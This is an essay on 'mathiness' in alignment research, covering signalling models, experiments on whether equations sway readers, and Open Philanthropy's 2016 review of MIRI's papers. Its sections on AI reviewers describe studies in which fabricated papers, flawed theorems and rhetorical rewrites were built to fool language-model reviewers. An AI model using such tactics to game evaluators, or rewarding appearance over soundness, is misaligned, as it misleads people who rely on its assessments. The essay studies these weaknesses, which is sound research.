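# Incentives that reward the appearance of rigor in alignment research

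## What mathiness is and why it can pay

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the aims that their developers and users intend. Some researchers run experiments on existing models. Others do conceptual alignment research, which uses mainly argument and theory to study what alignment would require and how it could fail. They often use formalism (definitions, equations, theorems and proofs). Much of it is necessary, but some makes a text look more rigorous than its argument is. Economists and machine learning researchers use the word "mathiness" for such mathematics, which impresses or obscures instead of clarifying or supporting the claim it accompanies.

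Formalism takes time to write, so researchers may produce mathiness because it is rewarded. Conference reviewers, grant evaluators and forum readers have to judge work they cannot fully check. They may therefore rely on legible output, meaning work whose quality an outsider can judge quickly from visible marks such as a publication, a theorem or a benchmark score. The pressure to produce such output may be strongest on independent researchers, who do alignment research on grants or savings without a post at a university, company or institute. Testing whether these incentives produce mathiness first requires a way to distinguish it from mathematics that is merely hard.

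### The term in economics and machine learning

The economist Paul Romer named this style in *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth* (2015). Good mathematical theory, in his account, ties each word tightly to a symbol and each symbol to something that people can measure. Robert Solow's theory of growth, for example, mapped the word "capital" onto a variable in the equations, and also onto national accounts data and machines that people could observe directly. Mathiness also mixes words and symbols but "leaves ample room for slippage" between them. Romer's leading example is a 2010 paper in which Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott added an input to production called "location". It has no unit of measurement, and they assumed without explanation that a country's supply of it is proportional to its population. Nothing in the equations establishes whether a 70-year-old retiree adds as much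 location as a five-year-old.

Slippage can occur even when each calculation is right. Robert Lucas and Benjamin Moll built a growth model on a hard-to-justify assumption about the distribution of knowledge. They then offered a more plausible version, in which knowledge starts out bounded and new knowledge arrives at a very low rate β, and called the two "observationally equivalent". Romer objected that the result depends on the order of two limits. If time runs to infinity first, growth in the plausible version tends to the same positive rate as in the original, however small β is. If β shrinks to zero first, growth at any given date tends to zero. Both limits are correct, but anyone who measures growth does so at some date, so the two versions would look quite different in the data and should not be called observationally equivalent.

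An outright error is not mathiness. Romer described a flaw in another proof by Lucas, which requires a fraction to be less than 1 even though a formula on the same page implies that it is greater than 1. He excused this as the kind of oversight that anyone who does mathematics will make, but he was troubled that no colleague, reviewer or editor had caught it before publication, which suggested that they were not reading the mathematics.

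Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt brought the term "mathiness" into machine learning in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), where they distinguished several forms of it. They described how mixing mathematics and prose can damage both, because vague definitions hide problems in the theory and the appearance of technical depth makes weak arguments in the prose look stronger.

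- **Spurious theorems.** Authors insert a theorem that lends authority to a paper without supporting its main claims. Steinhardt offered one of his own papers as an example, in which a discussion of "staged strong Doeblin chains" had little to do with the algorithm that the paper proposed. Another example is the paper that introduced Adam, a method for adjusting a neural network's parameters during training. It includes a theorem that Adam converges on convex problems, which have no misleading local minima, although the paper is mainly about non-convex ones. Later work showed the proof to be wrong.
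- **Claims that are neither clearly formal nor clearly informal.** Yann Dauphin and colleagues wrote that in high dimensions, all local minima of a certain kind of random function probably have an error close to the global minimum. That sounds like a theorem. Without one, a reader cannot tell whether the gap vanishes as the dimension grows or is just small for typical settings.
- **Loose appeals to theory.** Researchers often cite the "no free lunch" theorem to justify methods that come without guarantees, yet the theorem does not rule out methods that have them.

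Under the separate heading of misused language, Lipton and Steinhardt also criticised an equation in *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's influential book on the dangers of advanced AI. The equation relates "intelligence" to "optimization power" as though each were a single number.

They took their examples mostly from their own papers and those of established researchers they admired, and they wrote that showing one of these patterns does not make a paper bad. The label is also open to dispute. Romer asked another economist to join him in criticising one side of a debate about wealth and growth, and the economist replied, in Equitable Growth's *The Theory of Growth and Inequality*, that the mathiness was on the other side. Both men knew the models well. A charge of mathiness therefore needs an argument about a particular claim and a particular piece of formalism, not just a general impression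 of a paper.

### Correctness, difficulty, clarity and relevance

Such an argument is easier to make after distinguishing four properties of a formal result. A result is correct if the proof establishes the statement from the assumptions. It is difficult to the extent that finding or following it takes skill and work. It is clear if a reader can tell what the symbols stand for and what the author has assumed. It is relevant if, assuming it is correct, it bears on the safety problem it is said to address.

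Mathematical work can have some of these properties without the others. Lucas's proof was incorrect, but Romer did not think it obscured anything. The Doeblin chains were difficult but, by Steinhardt's own account, had limited relevance. An easy two-line result can be highly relevant, and clear presentation doesn't make a result relevant.

They also differ in what it takes to judge them. Difficulty is visible at a glance, or at least dense notation is. A mathematician who knows nothing about AI can check correctness, given enough time. Relevance is much harder, since it depends on what future AI systems will be like, and experts disagree about that. A hurried reviewer will thus find it easiest to reward difficulty and hardest to reward relevance. Lipton and Steinhardt suspected something similar in machine learning, where rapid growth had left too few experienced reviewers and the newer ones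 might be more easily fooled by spurious theorems. They labelled this as speculation. Their direct evidence was an anecdote: early in his PhD, an experienced colleague told Lipton that a paper needed more equations, because reviewers tend to take them as a sign of depth. (Psychologists have tested the same hunch in experiments.)

### The deletion test

To check a text for mathiness, a reader can list its main claims and replace each equation or proof with the plainest statement of what it was meant to establish. The reader then asks, for each claim, whether there is now less reason to believe it.

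In the Adam paper, deleting the theorem removes the support for a claim about convex problems. The experiments remain, and they are what supports the claim that Adam works well in practice. Romer's paper contains a case that comes out the other way. He argues that the benefit from an idea like the mobile phone depends far more on the size of the market than on whether the seller charges a monopoly price. In a simple version of his model, the total benefit to buyers and sellers is

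N(2m − 1)/m²

where N is the number of people in the market and m is the ratio of price to marginal cost. Raising m from 1 to 2 cuts the benefit by a quarter. Going from a village of a hundred people to a connected world of ten billion multiplies it by a hundred million. Without the algebra, a reader would have no means of comparing the two effects, and the claim would be a bare assertion.

Many cases fall between these. A theorem may support a narrow claim about a mathematical model while the surrounding prose makes a broad claim about the world. Deleting the theorem would then leave the narrow claim unsupported but wouldn't affect the broad one, which rests on whatever analogy connects the model to the world. This matters a good deal in alignment, where theorems usually describe idealised agents but the worry is about large neural networks.

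An earlier version of the idea appears in a 1906 letter by the economist Alfred Marshall, which Eric Rasmusen copied out as *Alfred Marshall on Mathematics in Economics*. Marshall advised a colleague to use mathematics as shorthand, translate the result into English, illustrate it with examples that matter in real life, and then "burn the mathematics". If he could find no such examples, he burned the English too. Lipton and Steinhardt suggested that authors ask themselves whether they would rely on their explanation to make predictions or to get a system to work.

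Marshall's advice goes too far as a rule for all writing. Paul Samuelson, who did much to make economics mathematical, held that most of its central ideas were mathematical to begin with. According to Bruegel's *Mathiness in economics*, a round-up of reactions to Romer, Samuelson called the attempt to put them into narrative "mental gymnastics of a peculiarly depraved type". The deletion test is less demanding than Marshall's advice, because it requires only that somebody be able to say what would be lost, even if the argument can't survive in prose.

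Even so, the deletion test can mislead. A reader who can't follow a proof may see no loss in deleting it and dismiss a hard argument as decoration. The test needs someone who understands the formalism, or an author willing to say which claim depends on it. It also doesn't account for how the author arrived at a claim. Mathematics can lead a researcher to an idea that afterwards stands well enough without it, as the mathematics Marshall burned presumably did for him.

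### What formalism is good for

Romer named mathiness to defend mathematics. In *My Paper "Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth"*, he wrote that mathiness is especially damaging because it can provoke a backlash against the genuine theory it imitates. He also thought some of the errors he found came from too little formalism. Michele Boldrin and David Levine, for example, had made false verbal claims that seemed to rest on known results, and Romer thought they would have caught the mistake if they had written down a formal argument tightly linked to their words.

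Formalisation has the same benefit in alignment. Words like "goal", "agent" and "optimise" can change meaning between one paragraph and the next without anyone noticing. An author who has to define them must decide whether a thermostat has a goal, or whether an agent's preferences may change over time, and critics then have something definite to attack. For some researchers, this clarity is the main purpose of formalising. In a comment on the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety 2024*, Alex Altair, who runs the small research group Dovetail, wrote that his work was not meant to solve most of the problems listed beside it. He hoped formalisation would help people understand the nature of the problems, so they could avoid them, postpone them, or solve them by other means.

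Formalism also allows proof, which is useful here because experiments on today's models give only indirect evidence about much more capable systems. A theorem applies to every system that satisfies its assumptions, including systems nobody has built. A proof cannot establish whether real systems will satisfy those assumptions, which is again a question of relevance, but stating them at least shows people what to look for. Defenders of theory add that experimenters need it to decide what to measure and how to interpret results, and that theorists identified several of the problems now studied in machine learning years before anyone could run the experiments.

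Finally, mathematical work is cheap to fund. A theorist needs little more than a salary, whereas an empirical team also needs engineers and computing power, so a funder can reasonably back a theoretical project with a small chance of success if the stakes are high. Supporters also expect such work to do less than most to make AI systems more powerful, although some theorists worry that ideas about planning and search could do so too. Because theory costs so little, someone with no employer and no computing budget can enter the field by writing it, and must then persuade strangers that it is good.

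### Who writes conceptual alignment research

Few people do this work. Arb Research's 2025 review of technical AI safety listed nine theoretical research agendas, most of which occupy ten full-time people or fewer. One is agent foundations, which seeks mathematical theories of reasoning, goals and decision in idealised agents. *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* (Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel et al., 2025) invited applications for a five-day conference on the subject, planned for around 35 attendees. The researchers include academics, staff of small nonprofit institutes and independent researchers. They publish on preprint servers, at machine learning conferences, and on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two discussion sites where readers vote on posts. Much of the money comes from philanthropic funders such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy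 until 2025), and some comes from British government agencies. Individuals often depend on much smaller grants. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists one fund that gives between $5,000 and $200,000 to individuals, independent researchers and new projects, and a platform, Manifund, that can make grants within days. Evaluators who decide that quickly have to rely on what they can see. Even Arb Research's reviewers, who spent about two hours on each entry and tried to include early-stage ideas, conceded that they had mostly captured "legible work on legible problems".

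### Theorems as costly signals

Economists have a standard model of how a judge can assess a quality that cannot be observed directly. The model relies on a costly signal, an observable act that is informative because it costs more for people who lack the quality. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) develops the model for education. In its example, an employer cannot tell apart two groups of workers, one whose work is worth 1 and another whose work is worth 2. Anyone can acquire an amount y of education, which costs the less productive workers y and the more productive workers y/2. Education has no effect on what either group produces.

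Suppose the employer pays 2 to everyone whose education reaches some threshold y* and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker will skip education if 1 > 2 − y*, that is, if the threshold is above 1. A more productive worker will acquire it if 2 − y*/2 > 1, that is, if the threshold is below 2. For any threshold between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers get the education, which makes the employer's belief that educated workers are more productive true. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice, and the employer could learn nothing from it.

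The sorting can be wasteful. If 30% of workers are more productive, an employer who ignored education would pay everyone the average, 1.3. With an education threshold of 1.5, the more productive workers are left with 1.25 after paying for their education and the others get 1, so both groups would be better off without the signal. A research funder gains something from the sorting because its money goes to better work, but applicants still have to spend effort on the display.

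Theorems in a grant proposal can work the same way. As an invented example, suppose that 30% of applicants are strong, and that theorems take weak applicants much more effort, so 90% of the strong and 20% of the weak include them. Out of 1,000 proposals, 410 contain theorems, and 270 of those, or about 66%, come from strong applicants. If theorems come to take little effort and the shares rise to 95% and 90%, only about 31% of the proposals with theorems come from strong applicants. The signal then fails, because choosing a proposal with theorems is hardly better than picking at random.

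| Out of 1,000 applicants | Theorems are costly | Theorems are cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Strong applicants who include theorems (of 300) | 270 | 285 |
| Weak applicants who include theorems (of 700) | 140 | 630 |
| Chance that a proposal with theorems is from a strong applicant | 66% | 31% |
| Chance that a proposal without theorems is from a strong applicant | 5% | 18% |

The last row helps explain why mathiness could persist after theorems have stopped being informative. Even when theorems take little effort to add, an applicant who leaves them out looks worse than one who includes them, because the few who leave them out are still more often weak. Each applicant therefore has a reason to include them, and the evaluator learns almost nothing from seeing them. Romer feared a further stage, similar to a used-car market where good cars disappear because buyers can't tell them from bad ones.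 Readers who had wasted their time on mathiness too often would stop taking any mathematics seriously, authors would stop doing the hard work of linking symbols to words, and eventually only mathiness would be left.

Some evidence from hiring suggests that a real signal becomes less informative when it becomes easy to produce. On Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short jobs, workers apply with a written proposal. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found that before language models spread, employers valued proposals tailored to the job, and that such proposals predicted whether the worker would complete it successfully. Afterwards, both patterns weakened sharply or disappeared. Galdin and Silbert also estimated a Spence-style model and used it to simulate the same market with no written signal. In the simulation, workers in the top fifth of ability were hired 19% less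 often, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the launch of an AI writing tool on the platform. The correlation between tailored proposals and callbacks fell by 52%, while the correlation between workers' reputation scores and callbacks rose by 22%. They found no change in overall hiring.

The shift towards reputation is the part most relevant to research funding. Evaluators who no longer trust theorems may rely instead on an applicant's affiliation and past record, which would favour established people over newcomers and independent researchers. There are signs of a similar loss of trust in scientific writing. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang et al., 2025) found that complex prose was associated with a higher chance of publication in manuscripts written without AI, but a lower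 chance in those written with it. Language models that write proofs can be expected to weaken trust in theorems in the same way.

A signal can also be reliable about the wrong quality. Spence noted that a characteristic may work as a signal for some jobs and not for others, because how hard it is to acquire can depend on one ability and not another. Theorems are plausibly easier to produce for people with mathematical skill, but not necessarily for people who choose relevant questions. In the first column of the table, if "strong" means mathematically skilled and 30% of proposals are relevant whatever the applicant's skill, a proposal with theorems comes from a skilled applicant 66% of the time and is relevant 30% of the time, the same as any other proposal. If skilled applicants are drawn to questions that yield clean theorems, so that only 20% of their proposals are relevant against 34%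 of other applicants' proposals, favouring theorems lowers the share of relevant proposals from about 30% to about 25%.

Experience may not correct the mistake. Spence's employer eventually learns how productive each worker is and adjusts the wage. A research funder soon learns from its grantees' published proofs whether they are good mathematicians, but it may wait many years to learn whether their work was relevant. Meanwhile, its confidence in theorems can keep growing. Higher stakes can make the problem worse. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models people who differ both in how they would act if nobody were judging them and in how easily they can inflate their behaviour when somebody is. As the rewards grow, observers learn more about the ability to inflate and less about the underlying behaviour.

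None of this requires dishonesty. Spence pointed out that a person acquiring an education "need not think of himself as signaling", and the same is true of a researcher who adds a theorem. She may enjoy proofs, have trained in a department where every paper had one, or have noticed that her proposals with theorems got funded. If evaluators favour formal work, its share will grow even if no author changes style to please them, because those who already write that way will be the ones who stay in the field. Mathiness in a text is therefore poor evidence of its author's motives. Evidence about motives has to come from other records, such as what reviewers asked for, what funders said they were rewarding, and how authors explained their choices.

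## Do readers rate work higher because it contains mathematics?

Adding theorems to a proposal helps an applicant only if judges rate the proposal higher for it, which the signalling model assumes they do. Researchers have tested this assumption by showing people the same abstract with and without a meaningless equation. Others have counted how often scientists cite papers with many equations. Since 2025, researchers have also run experiments on AI reviewers, which can score thousands of versions of a paper.

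### An equation that made no sense

For *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) recruited 200 American adults through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and paid them $0.50 for about five minutes' work. All reported a postgraduate degree (88% a master's, 12% a PhD) and some experience of reading research. Each read the abstracts of two well-cited papers, one about food sharing among foragers in the Torres Strait and the other about how a criminal record affects job applicants, and rated the quality of each from 0 to 100.

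Eriksson added a sentence to the end of one of the two abstracts, chosen at random. The sentence presented a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with an equation taken from a paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything the symbols could stand for.

On average, participants rated the abstract with the equation 4.7 points higher than the other one. Given how much the ratings varied, the true figure plausibly lies between about 2 and 8. That is modest. If the differences between ratings follow a bell curve, an equation would make an abstract win about 59% of comparisons instead of 50%. The average also hides large differences by field:

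| Field of degree | Participants | Average advantage of the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

The advantage was statistically clear only in the last two groups. The 69 participants trained in mathematics, science or technology showed no sign of favouring the equation, though a sample that small can't rule out a bonus of up to about 3 points. Participants who had read over 100 research reports favoured the equation at least as strongly as those who had read 10 to 100.

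Eriksson presumed that people without mathematical training couldn't evaluate the equation and so gave it the benefit of the doubt, but he did not test this. He also didn't test a version with an irrelevant sentence in plain words, so some of the 4.7 points may have come from the statement that the researchers had also built a model, rather than from the equation. Direct replications are hard to find, so the estimate of the effect's size rests on this one sample.

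Many people who judge alignment research have technical degrees, so they are most like the group that showed no effect. This is only partly reassuring, because Eriksson's equation was gibberish in its context and a trained reader could see that. The theorem in the Adam paper had defined symbols and a recognisable subject, so a mathematician glancing at it would have found nothing to object to. Finding a problem would have required asking whether the theorem supported the paper's main claim.

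### Why equations can cost citations

However, Tim Fawcett and Andrew Higginson found in *Heavy use of equations impedes communication among biologists* (2012) that ecology and evolution papers received 28% fewer citations for each additional equation per page of the main text, according to the mathematics blog The Aperiodical. Non-theoretical papers cited equation-heavy work less, while other theorists tended to cite long, equation-dense papers more. Equations in an appendix did not measurably reduce citations. In the University of Bristol's *Scientists struggle with mathematical details*, Fawcett said that the ideal remedy was to explain the mathematics more fully, but he expected journals short of space to resist and suggested appendices as a practical compromise.

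In 2015, Jonathan Kollmer, Thorsten Pöschel and Jason Gallas examined articles in *Physical Review Letters* and found a pattern much like the one in biology, but they argued that citation counts vary too widely to attribute it to mathematics. Higginson and Fawcett replied in 2016 that a better statistical analysis of the physics data did show citations declining as equations increased. Neither side could assign equations to papers at random, so the explanation may be that equation-heavy papers deal with narrower subjects, which fewer people have reason to cite.

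Even if the decline is real, it is compatible with Eriksson's result, because rating a paper is different from citing it. A reader can rate an abstract without following its mathematics, and mathematics she can't follow may impress her. A scientist who cites a paper has usually chosen to read it and understood enough to use it, and equations make that harder.

Peer review alone could also produce the pattern. Suppose a journal accepts papers that reviewers rate at 70 or above, and reviewers give 5 extra points for equations. Papers with equations then need an underlying quality of only 65. If submissions with and without equations are otherwise alike, the published papers with equations will be slightly weaker on average and might earn fewer citations, even if no reader minds equations.

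A grant evaluator is in much the same position as Eriksson's participants, because he has to score a proposal whether or not he will ever use the work. A low citation count years later would do little to deter an applicant who needs funding now. The result about appendices also suggests that authors can avoid the trade-off by announcing a theorem in the abstract and leaving the proof to an appendix, where it won't put readers off.

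### AI reviewers and unsound papers

Major machine learning conferences have begun to use language models in reviewing, as Nguyen, Hao and colleagues note in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026). Several teams have tried to fool language-model reviewers. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write papers about experiments that nobody had run. Each paper used either one or all of five tactics, which included adding a theorem whose proof looked rigorous but contained a subtle mistake.

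Three OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) then scored the papers. To decide which scores counted as acceptance, Jiang and colleagues had the same models review 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. They set one threshold at an average score of 7, which came closest to reproducing the conference's 31.7% acceptance rate. They set the other at 6.67 because they estimated that papers with that score or higher had at least an even chance of acceptance by human reviewers.

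| Tactic | Accepted at 7 | Accepted at 6.67 | At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated improvements | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Elaborate statistics | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polished presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| Theorem with a hidden gap | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
| Selective comparisons | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| All five | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

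The often-quoted 82% acceptance rate from Jiang and colleagues is for fabricated papers that exaggerated their improvements, not for those with proofs. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) points out that the rate also comes from AI reviewers, not a conference. At the stricter of two acceptance thresholds, fabricated papers with a flawed theorem did about as well as real submissions do at ICLR. This is a problem for AI reviewing, but it doesn't show that the theorem helped, because the study had no group of fabricated papers without any tactic. Papers that relied on polish alone did better than those with a theorem. The exact rates are also sensitive to small changes in scoring. The thresholds apply to an average of three scores and differ by the equivalent of one point from one reviewer, yet the rate for flawed theorems is 35% at the stricter threshold and 54% at the looser one.

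The reviewers' scores often didn't match their comments. When o3 raised an integrity concern about a paper with a flawed theorem, it still gave an acceptance-level score 41% of the time. Jiang and colleagues then explicitly told the reviewers to look for fabrication in a set of 50 real and 50 fabricated papers. The share of papers that drew a concern rose from 57% to 86%, but the share accepted at the stricter threshold also rose, from 28% to 44%.

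Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, came closer to Eriksson's design. They had two language models rewrite each of 120 ICLR 2026 submissions in opposite directions, for example making the technical prose more formal or plainer. Five AI reviewers then rated the originals and the rewrites on a scale from 1 to 10. More formal prose raised the average rating by 0.13 points, while plainer prose changed it by 0.03, an amount indistinguishable from zero. The formal versions therefore scored about a tenth of a point higher than the plain ones, equivalent to roughly one point on Eriksson's scale. The gain remained when a stricter prompt told the reviewers not to reward presentation for its own sake.

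Other changes had larger effects. Cautious wording about a paper's novelty lowered its score by 0.34 points under the ordinary prompt, and giving more prominence to its existing evidence raised it by 0.20. More sophisticated vocabulary and syntax made almost no difference. The rewriting models had to leave the equations unchanged, so the experiment tests the effect of a formal tone, not of added mathematics. Still, an author trying to please these reviewers would benefit more from a confident tone than a technical one.

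### Whether reviewers notice the flaw

Formalism can protect a weak argument only if the reviewer misses the weakness. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) planted flaws in 133 AI and language-processing papers, such as turning a correlation into a causal claim or adding a conclusion that the results did not support. For comparison, they made harmless changes to the same papers, such as switching between American and British spelling. For all 12 automatic reviewers they tested, the planted flaws had no significantly greater effect than the harmless changes on a review's score, tone or attention to soundness. To check that their method could detect an effect, they also edited some reviews to mention the flaw and lower the score, and the method clearly picked up the difference. When *ProReviewer* (2026) tested several systems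 on 115 of the flawed papers, the best one mentioned the planted error 27% of the time.

Newer models do considerably better. Nguyen and colleagues inserted errors into papers from eight fields, including mathematics and computational complexity. The best system they tested, which ran on GPT-5.5, caught 71.6% of the errors in a subset of 24 papers. It caught 70.0% of the faulty steps in proofs and arguments, but only 47.3% of small mathematical changes such as a flipped sign. With only a single prompt, GPT-5.5 found 59.8% of the errors and the much smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite found 14.7%. The earlier failures may therefore reflect the limits of older models more than those of AI reviewing in general. Nguyen and colleagues did not measure how often the systems raised false alarms on these papers, although false alarms were the most common reason users voted down comments from a public version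 of the best system.

All these tests concern errors, but a theorem can be correct and still have no bearing on the paper's main claim. AI reviewers seem weaker at spotting this kind of problem. Nguyen and colleagues also compared AI comments with those of the official human reviewers on 70 papers. Humans wrote 39% of all the comments but 80% of those about the paper as a whole, such as its novelty. Judging whether a theorem is relevant is more like assessing the whole paper than finding an error.

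Proofs have one advantage over experiments, since everything needed to check them should be on the page. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* describes audits that looked for hidden faults of method in AI-run research. With only the manuscript, the audits were right 53.7% of the time, on papers where guessing would have been right about half the time. With records of how the work was done, accuracy rose to 81.5%. A funder checking whether a theorem is correct, by contrast, needs an able reader more than the author's records.

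### Alignment funders as judges

None of these experiments used alignment funders, and AI reviewers are a poor substitute for them. In Li and colleagues' sample, AI reviewers' rankings of the original papers correlated with human reviewers' rankings at between 0.40 and 0.62, depending on the model and the prompt. *LLM-REVal* (2025) had human annotators judge 15 pairs of papers in which AI reviewers had most strongly favoured the AI-written paper over a matched human-written one. The annotators preferred the human-written paper in 57% of their judgments and the AI-written one in 33%, though pairs chosen for such a large gap will exaggerate the disagreement.

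Eriksson's participants spent a few minutes on two abstracts and had nothing at stake. Funders can question an applicant, call referees or pay an expert to read the proofs. First impressions probably matter most when grants are small and decisions take days, and least when a funder commissions a full review.

Somebody could test this by giving evaluators pairs of real proposals, with a correct but irrelevant theorem added to one of each pair at random and an equally irrelevant paragraph of prose added to the other. Finding enough evaluators would be difficult. If the effect were as large as in Eriksson's study and ratings varied as much, an experiment with one pair per person would need about 157 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Twenty evaluators with eight pairs each might be enough, provided they did not differ much in their taste for mathematics. For now, the best evidence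 about funders comes from reviews they have commissioned, such as Open Philanthropy's 2016 reviews of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's papers.

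## MIRI's papers before Open Philanthropy's reviewers, 2016 to 2017

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and for several years it mainly explained and publicised the problem of making advanced AI safe. In 2013 it took its present name and turned to technical research, most of it in agent foundations. By 2016 its annual budget was about $2 million. It worked outside mainstream academia, and few people had both the mathematics and the background to judge its work.

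Open Philanthropy, which was deciding how much to give MIRI, also found the work hard to assess. It organised an unusually thorough review, then published its reasoning, many of the reviews and MIRI's replies.

### Logical uncertainty and logical induction

Open Philanthropy examined five results, four of which concern "logical uncertainty". This is uncertainty about facts that a person could work out by thinking but hasn't yet, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, an example from *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016). Probability theory usually deals with facts that a person can learn only by looking, such as whether a coin landed heads. It requires that if A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, every statement implies that it is, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of the digit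 as of 1 + 1 = 2. That standard is no use for anyone with limited time. MIRI wanted a better one because it expected any advanced AI system to face questions that the system could not settle by deduction alone.

In MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016), Nate Soares, then its executive director, described solutions to two parts of the problem of logical uncertainty. *Inductive Coherence* deals with logical relationships between claims. A program's output can't be both odd and even, so a good reasoner should give those two claims probabilities that add up to at most 100%, even before it can run the program. Methods that are consistent only in the limit might assign 100% to both until they learn the answer. The paper defines a stricter standard and gives an algorithm that meets it.

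*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* deals with frequencies. About a tenth of the digits of π seem to be 7s, so a reasoner who can't compute a distant digit should think it about 10% likely to be a 7. The paper treats this as a problem of learning which forecasters to trust when some answers take a very long time to arrive. Standard methods can fail when, for example, a single coin toss settles a long run of answers and none of them arrives until the run is over. After a run of heads, a forecaster who always predicts heads has an excellent record but has got only one toss right. The paper's algorithm avoids this error by comparing forecasters on predictions spaced widely enough that each outcome is independent of the others.

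The simple methods for these two tasks turned out to be hard to combine. Scott Garrabrant, the lead author of both papers, developed logical induction while trying to combine them. It treats probabilities as prices. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 60 cents corresponds to a probability of 60%. Suppose that "this program outputs 3" and "this program outputs 4" both cost 60 cents. A trader can sell one share of each for $1.20 and will have to pay out at most $1, so she gains at least 20 cents. Or suppose that "this digit of π is a 7" costs 20 cents for digit after digit. A trader who sells a share each time will gain about 10 cents per share on average.

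Roughly, the logical induction criterion requires that no trader with limited tolerance for losses can make unlimited profits with an efficiently computable strategy. Prices that satisfy the criterion can't go on making either mistake, so a single rule covers both tasks. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable algorithm satisfies the criterion and derived many other properties from it. They also acknowledged that the algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and that its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that might be. They called their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

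These proofs are necessary by the deletion test, because without them a reader would have little reason to believe that one criterion has so many consequences. The proofs give much less support to the idea that logical induction will help make AI safe. In MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced the result, Soares was only "cautiously optimistic" that it would improve understanding of problems related to alignment.

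One of the other two results was an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy. The other, *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, concerns software that installs a new version of itself only after checking a proof that the new version is acceptable. Gödel's theorems prevent a sufficiently general logical system from proving its own consistency, so such a program can't simply trust every proof in its own logic. Fallenstein and Kumar built a partial workaround in HOL, a logic that some proof-checking software uses. It lets a program reason about a successor that reasons about its own successor, and so on to a fixed depth, provided certain very large sets exist.

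### How the review worked

Open Philanthropy had two of four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) review each of the four written papers. Steinhardt later co-wrote the paper on mathiness in machine learning. Open Philanthropy also commissioned seven computer science professors and one graduate student as outside reviewers. MIRI had asked it to keep the logical induction result confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, reviewed that result, after hearing a presentation. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda, especially its relevance to safety. Staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

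The organisers asked outside reviewers about the quality of the argument, its novelty, its difficulty and what it added to the theory of reasoning. They asked only the advisers whether it would reduce the risks of AI. The forms appear in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). On the advisers' form, the organisers labelled the section on significance for safety "most important" and made comments on difficulty optional. They asked the outside reviewers how long it would take somebody else to derive similar results.

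### What the reviewers found

Open Philanthropy summed up the reviewers' opinion of the work as "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". It compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It tentatively thought the research had limited potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other work it might fund, though some advisers thought versions of the research could be valuable. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

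The public reviews of the three finished papers differ more than this summary suggests. The table also gives the probability Soares assigned, before the reviews, that outside reviewers would call each paper "good".

| Paper | Soares's forecast of "good" | Outside reviewers on difficulty | Advisers on promise for AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 10% | About 20 people in the world could start such a project immediately | One said "fairly typical", the other "less promising than usual" |
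| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | No estimate of the time needed | Between "no special claim to relevance" and "less promising than usual" |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 8% | One said a day or two for a competent graduate student; the other said a couple of weeks for an expert, and longer to write up correctly | "Less promising than usual" or "no special claim to relevance" |

One outside reviewer of *Asymptotic Convergence* found several problems in its proofs, including one in a lemma that the main theorem depends on, but suspected that they could be fixed. An adviser who read the paper called its technical quality reasonable. Soares had told Open Philanthropy that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result incorrect. Soares (2016) conceded in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* that the proof was "a bit lax" and reported that a co-author had posted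 clarifications.

The outside reviewer who found the gaps also questioned MIRI's description of the theorem. MIRI had written on its website that the algorithm would, "in a specific technical sense", end up with the right probabilities for any series of observations that can be predicted at all. The reviewer said this sounded impressive but doubted it was a correct interpretation of the theorem, which assumes that one of the available forecasters is already making the best possible predictions. The reviewer also found it odd to assume unlimited computing power when the original question arose from a lack of it. Soares replied that prediction in this setting was so difficult that getting any result required strong assumptions. Since the paper states its assumptions and MIRI qualified its description, this is at most a mild case of the slippage that Romer described.

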